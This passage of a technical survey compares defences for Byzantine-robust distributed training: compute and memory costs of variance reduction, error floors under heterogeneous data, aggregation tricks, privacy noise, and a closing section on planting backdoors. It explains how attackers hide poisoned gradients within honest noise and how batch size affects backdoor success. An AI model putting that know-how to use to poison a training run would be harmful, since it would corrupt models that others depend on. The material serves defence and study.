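Counting only rounds leaves out much of the computation and memory a defence needs. A STORM worker computes two gradients per sample, a SAGA worker stores old gradients for its whole dataset, and a Byz-VR-MARINA worker occasionally has to process all its data before replying.

The table compares the remedies for a worker that has m = 10,000 samples and normally draws b = 100 per round. The last two rows assume that the worker makes a full pass over its data with probability p = b/m = 0.01. A vector means d numbers, one per model parameter. Extra memory excludes the current model and gradient.

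| Remedy | Gradient evaluations per round | In the example | Extra vectors stored | Sent per round | Fixed dataset needed | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch k times larger | kb | 1,900 for k = 19 | 0 | 1 vector | No | None |
| Momentum | b | 100 | 1 | 1 vector | No | None |
| STORM-type momentum | 2b | 200 | 2 | 1 vector | No | None |
| SAGA | b | 100 | m + 1 = 10,001 | 1 vector | Yes | One at the start |
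| Loopless SVRG | 2b + pm | 300 | 2 | 1 vector | Yes | At the start, then about every 100 rounds |
| PAGE-type (Byz-VR-MARINA) | 2(1 − p)b + pm | 298 | 1 | 1 vector | Yes | At the start, then about every 100 rounds |

The methods in the first two rows reduce noise by the same amount, since momentum with β = 0.9 matches a batch 19 times larger. Momentum takes one-nineteenth as many evaluations, but its gradient estimate lags behind the current gradient. In the last row, 99% of rounds take 200 evaluations and 1% take 10,000, for an average of 198 + 100 = 298.

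Every remedy sends one vector per worker per round, so total traffic depends mainly on the number of rounds. At four bytes per number, a vector takes 1.08 MB for a network with 270,000 parameters and 28 GB for one with 7 billion. With compression, traffic also depends somewhat on how many entries each message contains. Li and colleagues criticize Byz-VR-MARINA for sending uncompressed vectors in the rounds that use full gradients. If workers send a tenth of the entries in other rounds, the full-gradient rounds raise average traffic by only 9% in the example, but each message in them is ten times the usual size.

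### What a SAGA worker has to store

A SAGA table holds m·d numbers for a worker with m samples and a model with d parameters. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, each of eight workers had 6,250 images and the network had about 270,000 parameters. A SAGA table would take 6,250 × 270,000 × 4 bytes, or 6.75 GB per worker. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each stored gradient would take 28 GB, and 1,000 samples would need 28 TB.

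Wu and colleagues trained a neural network small enough to avoid a memory problem. It had about 40,000 parameters and each worker held 1,200 images, so each worker's table took roughly 190 MB.

Linear models avoid almost all of SAGA's memory cost. In logistic regression, the gradient of a sample's loss is the sample's feature vector multiplied by one number, the predicted probability minus the true label. The worker already has the features, so it stores only that number for each sample. For the a9a dataset, this takes 130 kB instead of 16 MB. Good results for SAGA on logistic regression are therefore weak evidence that it could be used to train a neural network.

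A worker could also divide its data into fixed batches and store one gradient per batch. With 50 batches of 125 images, the 6.75 GB table shrinks to 54 MB. But for the 7-billion-parameter model, each stored gradient still takes 28 GB.

### Waiting for full passes

In Byz-VR-MARINA, the server uses one random bit to tell all honest workers when to make a full pass, so they all do so in the same round. In the example, that round takes 50 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Sharing the bit is still better than having each worker decide independently. With 20 workers, at least one would then make a full pass in 18% of rounds, and the server would have to wait for it each time.

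Full passes are especially inefficient when workers' datasets differ in size. In an ordinary round every worker draws 100 samples, but a full pass lasts until the worker with the most data finishes. If one worker has 100,000 samples and the others have 10,000 each, the others are idle for 90% of that round.

The server also needs a time limit, because a Byzantine worker may never reply. The limit must be about 50 times longer in rounds that require a full pass over the data, and an attacker can make the server wait that long. Gorbunov and colleagues compare methods by communication rounds, so their comparison leaves out this waiting time.

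Byz-VR-MARINA begins with a full pass over the data. If a language model is trained on streamed data and uses each token once, that pass takes as much computation as the entire training run. A large batch can replace the full pass, but its size depends on the accuracy required. *Convergence Analysis of STORM Under Different Geometries* (2026) gives the batch size for PAGE under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition as 2σ²/(με), where ε is the permitted gap between the loss and its minimum. With σ² = 100, μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 samples. STORM needs no large-batch refreshes because it mixes in a fresh gradient at every step.

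### Samples that change between visits

SAGA and SVRG assume that a sample has the same loss function every time the worker draws it. Defazio and Bottou (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, describe three common techniques that break this assumption:

- Data augmentation crops or flips each image at random, so the old and new gradients may belong to different versions of the image.
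- Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero, usually half, so the two gradients come from different parts of the network.
- Batch normalisation rescales a sample's internal values using the rest of its batch, so the sample's loss depends on which others the worker happened to draw.

This problem can be partly fixed. Defazio and Bottou reused the same random crop or flip for the snapshot and the later step, which lowered the variance on a small network. A worker can do the same with dropout by storing each sample's random seed. STORM needs even less bookkeeping because it evaluates both models within one round.

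Language models mostly avoid these three problems because their developers now rarely use any of these techniques (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *MARS*). The models also often train on streamed data, which rules out SAGA and full passes anyway.

### Classical variance reduction in deep networks

Even with these repairs, SVRG did badly on larger networks. Defazio and Bottou measured its gradient variance relative to that of plain SGD while training four image classifiers on CIFAR-10. An SVRG step takes about three times as much computation as an SGD step, so the ratio has to fall below 1/3 to justify the extra work. A ratio of 2 means that the old gradient is uncorrelated with the new one, so subtracting it only adds noise.

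On LeNet, an old design with 62,000 parameters, SVRG cut the variance by a factor of two to four early in training. On two modern networks with 1.5 and 1.7 million parameters, it increased the variance for most of each pass over the data until the first cut in step size, at epoch 150. The larger networks' parameters moved away from the snapshot faster, so it quickly went out of date. After 2% of a pass, SVRG only halved the variance, and after 11% the variance was already higher than SGD's.

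SVRG trained the larger networks slightly more slowly than SGD. SARAH-style methods, the family from which Byz-VR-MARINA takes its estimator, did not converge reliably. Defazio and Bottou attribute this to errors that build up between full gradients.

These tests had no Byzantine workers, but the variance measurements matter for robustness. If SVRG doubles the variance of honest messages, an attacker who hides by staying within a fixed number of standard deviations of their mean can deviate about 1.4 times as far. Defazio and Bottou also warn that small networks on MNIST are a poor guide to harder problems, and Wu and colleagues' neural network test used a small network on MNIST.

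#### A weaker correction

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, found that the correction SVRG subtracts is too large. They multiplied it by a coefficient and calculated the value that would minimise the variance. The optimal coefficient stayed near 1 for logistic regression but fell to about 0.4 for a four-layer network. If the old and new gradients are equally noisy, an optimal coefficient of 0.4 means their correlation is also 0.4. The best possible correction then removes 0.4² = 16% of the variance. Tripling the batch takes about the same amount of computation and removes 67%.

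Their practical method, α-SVRG, starts with a coefficient between 0.5 and 1 and lowers it steadily to zero. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the AdamW optimiser. These are the results for the two largest networks:

| Network | Method | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | AdamW | 2.817 | 81.6% |
| | with SVRG | 3.309 | 78.0% |
| | with α-SVRG | 2.806 | 81.6% |
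| ConvNeXt-B | AdamW | 2.644 | 83.7% |
| | with SVRG | 3.113 | 80.8% |
| | with α-SVRG | 2.642 | 83.1% |

The coefficient in α-SVRG prevents SVRG from making training worse but brings almost no further benefit, and the method requires about three times as much gradient computation. α-SVRG did better on smaller datasets. In a test of different batch sizes, it outperformed AdamW only with large batches, where gradient noise is least of a problem.

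#### The overfitting criticism

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues object in *Bant* (AAAI 2026) that variance reduction converges only moderately well in deep learning and is prone to overfitting. They cite Defazio and Bottou, who support the first point but report no overfitting. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, α-SVRG slightly lowered ConvNeXt-B's training loss while validation accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is only weak evidence that variance reduction generally overfits.

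Molodtsov and colleagues also criticise Gorbunov and colleagues for not measuring test accuracy. Gorbunov and colleagues measured the distance to the minimum loss, which is reasonable for checking a convergence theorem. But they experimented only on logistic regression, so their results do not show that Byz-VR-MARINA would produce a good neural network.

### Newer corrections for language models

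STORM-type corrections have had more success than SVRG, though it is doubtful that noise reduction is the reason. MARS adds a STORM correction, multiplied by a strength s between 0 and 1, to optimisers such as AdamW. Yuan and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a validation loss of 2.58 using 28 billion tokens with MARS and 50 billion with AdamW.

Most of their experiments used a shortcut. Instead of evaluating the new samples at the old model, the shortcut subtracts the previous round's gradient, which came from different samples. This saves the second gradient evaluation, but the noise no longer cancels. With constant s and no gradient clipping, the formula simplifies to

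(1 − s) · (ordinary momentum) + s · (latest gradient)

The shortcut therefore reduces lag by giving the latest gradient more weight, but the result is noisier than ordinary momentum. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.1, its variance is 0.071σ² instead of 0.053σ², whereas a defence against Byzantine workers needs lower variance. Yuan and colleagues found the exact two-gradient version only marginally better, which suggests that cancelling noise contributed little to their gains.

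Two independent benchmarks give different results for MARS. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) tested the shortcut and ranked it in the top two of eleven optimisers for a 720-million-parameter model. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned every optimiser carefully and found that those of MARS's type were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW.

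Wen and colleagues suggest that MARS did well in the other benchmark because the batches there were small and noisy. But Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with small batches and improved with larger ones. The formula above fits this finding, because extra weight on the latest gradient does the most harm when that gradient is noisy.

*Accelerating LMO-Based Optimization via Implicit Gradient Transport* (Jang and Lee, 2026) aims to get the benefit of STORM with one gradient per round instead of two, computed at a point ahead of the current model. With β = 0.9 that point is nine steps ahead, which offsets the nine-round average age of the gradients in the momentum vector. For normalised updates such as Muon, the method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 rounds, compared with 1/ε⁴ for ordinary momentum and 1/ε³ for STORM. The proof requires the curvature of the loss to change smoothly.

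*Randomized Momentum Transport with Cheap Predictors* (2026) keeps the STORM correction but evaluates it only with probability q in each round, and otherwise uses a prediction that takes little compute. With q = 0.1, a worker computes 1.1 gradients per sample on average instead of 2. This adds variance equal to the prediction's mean squared error times (1/q − 1), which is 9 for q = 0.1. A poor prediction could therefore restore some of the variance that STORM removes, making it easier for Byzantine workers to hide. Both papers study training without Byzantine workers, so how well either idea works under attack is an open question.

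### Equal rounds or equal gradient evaluations?

Published comparisons use both measures, and which method does better can depend on the measure. Gorbunov and colleagues set p so that a Byz-VR-MARINA worker computes on the order of b gradients per round, and they call this a fair comparison, but the number is about 3b. The table below converts the earlier comparison of bounds, with b = 100 and m = 10,000, from rounds into gradient evaluations per worker. The counts include the first full pass of Byz-VR-MARINA.

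| Target gradient norm | Momentum | STORM | Byz-VR-MARINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 280 | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 160,000 | 98,000 | 135,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 billion | 80 million | 12.5 million |

At a target of 0.1, Byz-VR-MARINA needs the fewest rounds, but STORM needs the fewest gradients. At 0.01, Byz-VR-MARINA needs the fewest of both. The bounds omit numerical constants, so the results could easily differ in practice, especially in the middle row.

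Experiments also differ in what they hold equal across methods. Yang et al. and Dorfman et al. gave competing methods the same number of gradient evaluations. Wu et al. gave them the same number of rounds, which favoured SGD with batches of 50 over Byrd-SAGA. In their image experiments, Li et al. gave them the same number of steps, which favoured Byz-VR-DM21 because it computes two gradients per sample.

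Gorbunov and colleagues gave every method batches of 32, but a momentum worker could have used batches of about 96 with the same amount of computation as Byz-VR-MARINA. An operator with limited computing power would want the methods compared at equal computation, while one with slow connections would care more about the number of communication rounds, so a useful experiment would report results by both measures.

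Tuning also matters. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline could make training up to twice as fast, and that the ranking of optimisers can change late in training, as the learning rate falls. Gorbunov and colleagues tried only three step sizes, a factor of ten apart, so some methods may have been better tuned than others.

### Who pays

The server cannot identify the Byzantine workers, so it must assign the extra gradient evaluations for variance reduction to every worker. Only the honest workers are certain to compute them. If 16 of 20 workers are honest and STORM adds 100 gradient evaluations per worker per round, the honest workers together compute 16 million extra gradients over 10,000 rounds.

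The defence uses extra resources whether or not anyone attacks. An operator can't easily turn it on only during an attack, because attacks such as ALIE are designed to look like ordinary noise. Momentum is the precaution that takes the least computation, and most training already uses some form of it. But ordinary training needs only one momentum vector, which the machines can divide among themselves, whereas worker momentum needs one per worker. For 20 workers and 7 billion parameters, the momentum vectors take up 560 GB in total instead of 28 GB.

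A data centre's operator pays for the extra computation, memory and communication, but in federated learning and volunteer projects they use up the participants' own electricity, battery life and memory, and those with the weakest machines may leave. Losing honest workers also weakens the defence. If four of 20 workers are Byzantine and four honest ones drop out, the Byzantine share rises from 20% to 25%, and the lowest possible κ rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

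Larger batches can also reduce accuracy, as they did in Yang and colleagues' runs without attackers, so an operator who uses them to guard against an attack may end up with a worse model if no attack occurs.

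## What lower gradient noise does not fix

Having every worker send its full gradient in every round would remove all gradient noise, but attackers could still hide among honest workers whose data differ. Noise also returns if workers add it to protect their privacy. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor doesn't need the model to fail, so a guarantee that training converges offers little protection.

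### The error floor from different data

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with a single parameter x, and up to two of them may be Byzantine. Each hospital's loss is (x − c)²/2, so its full gradient is x − c and its loss is lowest at x = c. Eight hospitals send gradients with c = 0 and two send gradients with c = 10.

- If all ten hospitals are honest, their average loss is lowest at x = 2.
- If the two unusual hospitals are Byzantine and have invented their data, the honest loss is lowest at x = 0.

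The server receives the same ten gradients in both cases at every x it tries. The model it returns must therefore be at least 1 away from the minimum in one of the cases, and in that case the squared gradient norm at the returned model is at least 1.

In the first case, eight gradients are at distance 2 from the mean and two are at distance 8, so ζ² = (8 · 4 + 2 · 64)/10 = 16. For a general Byzantine share δ, the same calculation gives a floor of δζ²/(4(1 − δ)), which is 1 in this example. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in their bucketing paper that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient norm below order δζ².

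Keeping a record of each worker's messages helps against noise, but it does not help here because the same two hospitals send the unusual gradients in both cases. Momentum, SAGA and larger batches therefore cannot lower this floor.

Allouah and colleagues proved that robust gradient descent with full gradients finds a model whose squared gradient norm is at most 4κζ² + 4LF₀/T after T rounds. This matches the lower bound, apart from constants, if κ is of order δ, as it is for good aggregators.

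Shi and colleagues showed that κζ² is also the best possible order if κ is all one knows about the aggregator. They constructed two problems with different minima and a κ-robust aggregator that returns the same output on both. Any method that uses this aggregator produces the same models in both problems, so it cannot reach both minima. Their bound describes the worst aggregator with a given κ, while the δζ² bound applies even to the best aggregator. With five Byzantine workers among 25, δ is 0.2 but the proven κ of the geometric median is 7.1, so a better aggregator may lower the floor considerably.

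#### When disagreement grows with the gradient

These bounds assume a fixed limit on ζ². If the permitted disagreement is ζ² + B²‖∇F(x)‖² instead, the floor of order κζ²/(1 − κB²) that Ruan and colleagues proved is tight, and it requires κB² < 1. Inserting the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), turns the expression into

fζ²/(n − (2 + B²)f)

This equals an earlier lower bound for deterministic algorithms that Ruan and colleagues cite. The bound grows without limit as the Byzantine share approaches 1/(2 + B²). With B² = 2, a method can tolerate less than a quarter of workers being Byzantine, compared with less than half when B² = 0.

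A very large model may fit every honest worker's data at once, so that their losses share a minimum. Then ζ² can be zero even though the workers hold different data, and the floor disappears if κB² is small enough.

Ruan and colleagues tested how B² affects training on a one-parameter problem with only honest workers and an aggregator that always makes the largest error κ allows. The final error rose with B². Raising κ from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the error and narrowed the range of B² that training could withstand. By the formula, this change in κ lowers the limit on B² from 20 to 5.

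### The factor of 1/p in Byz-VR-MARINA's guarantee

Byz-VR-MARINA, which computes full gradients with probability p in each round, has a weaker guarantee than plain gradient descent when workers' data differ. For non-convex losses, Gorbunov and colleagues proved a floor of 12κζ²/p in the notation used here. At p = 0.01, this floor is a hundred times as high as it would be if every round used full gradients. With κ = 1/3, the best possible value for five Byzantine workers among 25, the theorem then guarantees only that the gradient norm falls to about 20ζ.

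Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21, the double-momentum methods that Li and colleagues published in 2026, avoid this factor. Both have a floor of 32κζ², which corresponds to a gradient norm of about 3.3ζ in the same example. Including all constants, their floor is 37.5 times lower than Byz-VR-MARINA's at p = 0.01.

The factor of 1/p may come from the proof more than from the method. Differences in data create a lasting error only in full-gradient rounds, where the squared aggregation error is at most κζ². Later rounds carry this error forward, but the next full-gradient round replaces it instead of adding to it. Errors that arise between full-gradient rounds shrink as the steps get shorter. Analysing the two kinds of round separately gives a floor of about 2κζ², without this factor.

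Gorbunov and colleagues are inconsistent about the factor 1/p. Their theorem for losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition has a floor of 12κζ²/μ, without this factor, but their comparison table includes it for these losses too.

### Averaging across workers

The server can reduce the effect of differences between workers' data by averaging messages from different workers before it applies the robust aggregator. This can bring a mediocre aggregator's error closer to the δζ² floor, but not below it.

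#### Bucketing

In bucketing, the server shuffles the messages, divides them into groups of s and passes the group averages to the aggregator. Averaging reduces the spread of honest messages by a factor of about s.

One false message spoils its whole group, which limits how large the groups can be. Splitting 17 workers into pairs gives nine groups, one with a single worker. Four Byzantine workers can spoil at most four of these, so the honest groups keep their majority. Splitting them into threes gives only six groups, and four Byzantine workers could spoil most of them.

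Allouah and colleagues also object to the random shuffling. Shuffling reduces the spread on average, but an unlucky division may leave the groups far apart. This randomness remains even when workers send full gradients.

#### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues' alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no random draw and replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages nearest to it, including itself.

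Suppose five honest workers send −1, five send +1, and one Byzantine worker also sends +1. The honest mean is 0, but the median is +1. Mixing averages each message with its ten nearest:

- A message of −1 becomes the average of five values of −1 and five of +1, which is 0.
- A message of +1 becomes the average of six values of +1 and four of −1, which is 0.2.

The median of the mixed messages is 0.2, so the error is a fifth of what it was.

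In general, mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). This bound is useful mainly when attackers are rare. For the geometric median with 25 workers, mixing lowers the proven bound from 4.4 to 1.8 with one Byzantine worker and from 4.8 to 4.0 with two. With three or more, the bound is higher with mixing than without it. Mixing also compares every pair of messages, which takes time proportional to dn².

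Experiments show larger gains than the bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and data that differed extremely between workers. The honest workers used momentum with β = 0.9. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during training under the most harmful of five attacks, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Aggregator | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
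|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing gave every aggregator its best worst-case result, though not its best result under every attack. The geometric median alone reached 92.0% under ALIE, compared with 81.3% with mixing, but fell to 57.9% under sign flipping. An operator cannot choose the attack, so the worst case is the more useful measure.

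Even the best figure in the table is 19 points below the 98.0% that ordinary training reached without attackers. Momentum had already reduced the gradient noise in all these runs, so the differences in data probably account for much of the remaining gap.

#### Resampling combined with SAGA

Averaging across workers and correcting each worker's noise address different parts of the spread, so a method can use both. *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines them. Honest workers send SAGA-corrected gradients. The server then creates n new messages, each the average of s messages drawn at random, and takes their geometric median. It uses each original message at most s times, so a false one can spoil at most s of the new messages.

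In an example with five honest messages, one false message and s = 2, resampling lowers the spread of the unspoiled messages from 8 to 5. With many workers, the spread falls by a factor of about s.

For strongly convex losses, the proven floor on the squared distance from the minimum is

5 · (n − 1)/(sn − 1) · Cₛ² · ζ²/μ², where Cₛ = (2 − 2sδ)/(1 − 2sδ)

The floor does not contain σ², because SAGA removes the gradient noise as training converges. Resampling lowers the floor through the fraction (n − 1)/(sn − 1) but raises it through Cₛ, which is calculated as if the Byzantine share were s times as large. The method can therefore tolerate fewer than n/(2s) Byzantine workers, which is less than a quarter of all workers when s = 2.

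With 30 workers, three of them Byzantine, choosing s = 2 lowers the floor by about 31% compared with no resampling. With six Byzantine workers, the same choice makes the floor 2.5 times as high as it is without resampling.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless saw a clear benefit with six Byzantine workers among 30. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST and gave each worker images of only one digit. The six Byzantine workers held all the images of two digits but sent copies of one honest worker's messages. No method could learn those two digits, so the best possible accuracy was 80%.

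The combined method reached about 73% accuracy. Resampling with plain gradients also resisted the attack but was less accurate. Byrd-SAGA, which lacks resampling, did much worse, as did Krum. The combined method also worked with s = 3 and s = 4, although six attackers exceed the theoretical limit for both.

Byrd-SAGA did well without resampling in a neural network test on MNIST with only three attackers among 30 workers. On COVTYPE, with three attackers among 21 workers, combining Byrd-SAGA with resampling clearly beat using either alone.

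These results depend on a mild attack. Copying an honest worker gives that worker's data too much weight but introduces no false gradient. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, it was the least harmful of the five attacks for almost every defence. Bucketing, which resembles resampling, reached only 40% to 56% under ALIE. Peng and colleagues did not test ALIE, so it remains uncertain how well their method resists hidden attacks when workers have different data.

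### Noise added to protect privacy

Gradients can reveal the data a worker used to compute them. To prevent this, workers can add random noise to their messages, but the noise also makes attackers' messages harder to distinguish from honest ones.

The usual standard for privacy is differential privacy, which limits how much any one sample can affect what an observer sees. For any two datasets that differ in one sample, and any set of possible messages, the probability of a message in that set under one dataset is at most e^(εₚ) times the probability under the other, plus δₚ. Smaller values of εₚ and δₚ mean stronger privacy.

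#### How much noise privacy requires

The amount of noise follows from how far one sample can move the message:

1. The worker shortens any sample's gradient that is longer than a limit R. This is called clipping.
2. Replacing one of the b samples then moves their average by at most 2R/b.
3. To conceal a change of that size, the worker adds normally distributed noise to each coordinate, with standard deviation s ≈ (2R/b) · √(2 ln(1.25/δₚ))/εₚ.
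4. The noise variances of the d coordinates add up to d · s² = 8R²d · ln(1.25/δₚ)/(b²εₚ²).

The total variance of privacy noise grows in proportion to the number of parameters and shrinks with the square of the batch size b, while the variance of ordinary gradient noise shrinks only as 1/b. If a model has a hundred times as many parameters, a batch ten times as large keeps the total variance of the privacy noise the same.

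*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* also gives a formula that requires less noise. It accounts for the server not knowing which samples a worker drew, which provides some privacy by itself. The table compares both formulas for R = 1, εₚ = 0.5, δₚ = 10⁻⁵, a model with 100,000 parameters and a dataset of 60,000 samples.

| Batch size b | Ordinary gradient noise, at most | Privacy noise, simple formula | Privacy noise, better formula |
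|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 15,000 | 34 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 150 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

Even with the better formula, privacy noise is hundreds of times larger than gradient noise. If κ = 1/3, the downhill condition requires a gradient norm above 3.3 at b = 50, above 0.62 at b = 500, and above 0.14 at b = 5,000. Clipping keeps the true gradient's norm at or below 1, so the condition cannot be met at b = 50.

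These figures describe the privacy of a single round, and the total loss of privacy accumulates over rounds.

Momentum also reduces privacy noise, because workers draw new noise in every round and much of it cancels in a running average. With β = 0.9, the variance of this noise falls by a factor of 19, as it does for gradient noise. SAGA and SVRG corrections cannot remove privacy noise, because they subtract errors that recur whenever a worker draws the same sample, and the worker adds fresh privacy noise to each message after correcting it.

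#### Why older guarantees fail

Many earlier proofs require the noise to stay small compared with the true gradient at every model. Near a solution, the gradient approaches zero but the noise added for privacy does not. No aggregator can therefore satisfy this condition, no matter how weak the privacy requirement is.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience* relaxes the condition so that it applies only where the gradient norm exceeds a threshold η. Training can then bring the norm down to about η. But η² must be at least of order

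d · ln(1/δₚ)/(b · m · εₚ)

where m is the size of the dataset. Larger batches and larger datasets therefore allow a more accurate model, while stronger privacy and more parameters do the opposite.

Tests with neural networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST supported this advice. Larger batches and a suitable aggregator improved accuracy under ALIE, and with careful tuning the models learned reasonably well despite privacy noise. In most cases, these settings matter much less when workers need only privacy or only robustness. The proof relies on an older and more restrictive definition of Byzantine resilience.

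#### Clipping with double momentum

Several proofs assume that gradients have a fixed maximum length, which is false even for a simple quadratic loss. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its method, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, combines clipping and two running averages with a robust aggregator. The analysis requires a smooth loss and gradient noise that rarely takes extreme values, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of only on average.

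The conflict with privacy remains in the error bound. The privacy terms grow with the square root of the number of parameters. The term due to Byzantine workers depends on σ and the initial loss as well as on ζ, so it does not vanish when all workers hold the same data. Without privacy noise, this term depends only on δ and ζ².

Islamov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with two small neural networks, and the results supported its effectiveness. But MNIST is an easy task, and small networks need much less privacy noise than large ones, so these tests are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a large model.

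A trusted server could avoid much of the conflict by adding the noise itself after aggregation, so the honest messages would stay as similar to one another as before. But participants would have to send the server their unprotected gradients, and many of them want protection from the server.

### Backdoors and smaller batches

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. An attacker who plants one wants training to succeed, since nobody would use a broken model.

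The case for larger batches is based mostly on attacks that try to ruin the model. For backdoors, however, a 2025 study of hyperparameters in federated learning found that attacks became less effective, by up to 36 percentage points, when honest workers used smaller batches.

A likely reason is that a worker in federated learning usually takes many training steps on its own data and then sends the total change in its model, rather than sending one gradient per round. A worker that passes twice over 640 samples takes 20 steps with batches of 64 but 80 with batches of 16. More steps usually produce a larger change, so honest workers may overwrite more of what the attackers have planted.

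When each worker sends one gradient per round, a smaller batch adds no extra steps and only makes the gradient noisier. Baruch and colleagues hid a backdoor within a fraction of a standard deviation of the honest mean, so more noise lets an attack like theirs hide a larger change. Larger batches should therefore make backdoors harder to plant in this setting, although a smaller change may still be enough.

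The advice to enlarge batches therefore does not automatically apply to federated learning with many local steps. Changing the batch size also changes the number of local steps, unless the operator changes the number of passes over the data in proportion. If the new batch size strengthened a backdoor, test accuracy would not reveal it. To check for this, the operator could plant a known trigger in a trial run and measure how often the model responds to it at each batch size.
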